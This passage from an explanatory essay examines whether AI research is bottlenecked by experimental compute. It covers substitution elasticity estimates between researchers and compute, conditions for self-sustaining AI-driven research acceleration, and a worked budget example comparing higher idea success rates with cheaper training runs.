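The researchers still had to train many small models to find the best learning rate, because the theory did not predict it. The theory covered only width, so they had to test whether the settings carried over to deeper networks and longer training. Settings that stop a model from memorizing its data did not carry over reliably. The researchers also had to train the large model to learn how good it was.

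The theory saved compute by making each trial much smaller, but it did not improve the guesses. It also gave a reason to trust the small trials, which are usually hard to trust. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. A lab that tested only on small models might therefore undervalue some of its best ideas.

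### How far can research labour replace compute?

Economists study the same problem by asking how much more research a company could do with ten times as many researchers and the same compute. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute and companies respond by using twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1. A larger increase in compute per researcher would mean a higher σ.

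Suppose labour and compute have equal weight in the standard formula. With σ at 2.6, ten times as many researchers would do about 4.6 times as much research on the same compute. With σ at 0.5, they would do 1.8 times as much, and adding more could never raise output above twice its original level. With σ at zero, extra researchers would add nothing.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated compute itself as the input, they got 2.58, so researchers can replace compute fairly well. When they instead used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, they got −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking doesn't help without more large experiments.

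The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that experiments at their scale became more expensive. Whether better reasoning can replace compute therefore depends on whether researchers need large experiments or can learn enough from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu include the ability to extrapolate from small experiments in their model, but they assume it stays constant over time. A lab that can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of full size can in effect run a thousand times as many large experiments on the same compute. Yang and colleagues improved this ability for learning rates, and an AI that kept improving it for other questions would ease the bottleneck even if σ were zero.

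Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak. They have only 27 yearly observations from four companies, and they had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of its research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. The sources may define research differently, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong. In one check, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements.

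Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Using AI agents as the extra labour would cost less. It would cost even less to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

They also estimate whether AI could speed up its own development without any growth in staff or compute. They calculate that this would require each additional point on the Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure is about 9%, though they think it has been rising.

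Jaffe and Sherburn add better experimental judgement to this calculation. If their trend continues and real AI research behaves like their tasks, each point on the index makes experimental compute about 15% more effective. If AI directed all experiments and no money went to human researchers, this gain would make the acceleration self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of spending still went to people, the acceleration would be self-sustaining for only about half of those values, and for none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

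*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents another economic model, which leaves out experimental compute. Its author warns that this compute could be a strong complement to research labour, so the model can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop such an acceleration.

### Doubling the success rate or halving the cost of a run

Suppose a lab has 90,000 chip-hours, each experiment takes 40, and one idea in ten works. If every experiment gives a clear result, the lab can run 2,250 experiments and will find about 225 improvements. Doubling the success rate would raise that to about 450, and so would halving the chip-hours each experiment takes.

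Real experiments are noisier, and labs usually confirm a promising result at a larger scale. Suppose the 40-hour run detects 80% of the ideas that work but also passes 5% of those that don't. Every idea that passes then gets a 400-hour run, which is always accurate. In 100 small runs, the lab detects, on average, eight of the ten good ideas and wrongly passes 4.5 of the 90 bad ones. The small runs take 4,000 chip-hours and the 12.5 large ones take 5,000, so finding eight improvements takes 9,000 chip-hours. The table shows what the lab gets from its whole budget.

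| Change | Small runs | Large runs | Confirmed improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 125 | 80 |
| Success rate doubled to 20% | 750 | 150 | 120 |
| Small runs at half the cost | 1,286 | 161 | 103 |
| All runs at half the cost | 2,000 | 250 | 160 |
| Every idea works, so no small runs | 0 | 225 | 225 |

Doubling the success rate now gives 50% more improvements, because each improvement still needs a large run. That is a bigger gain than from halving the compute used for small runs, which lets more bad ideas through to the large runs. Halving the compute used for all runs still doubles the number of improvements. With better ideas, the lab does fewer small runs but more large ones.

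Even a tenfold better success rate, with every idea working, would bring less than three times as many improvements. To gain more, the lab would need cheaper large runs, or forecasts reliable enough to let it skip some of them.
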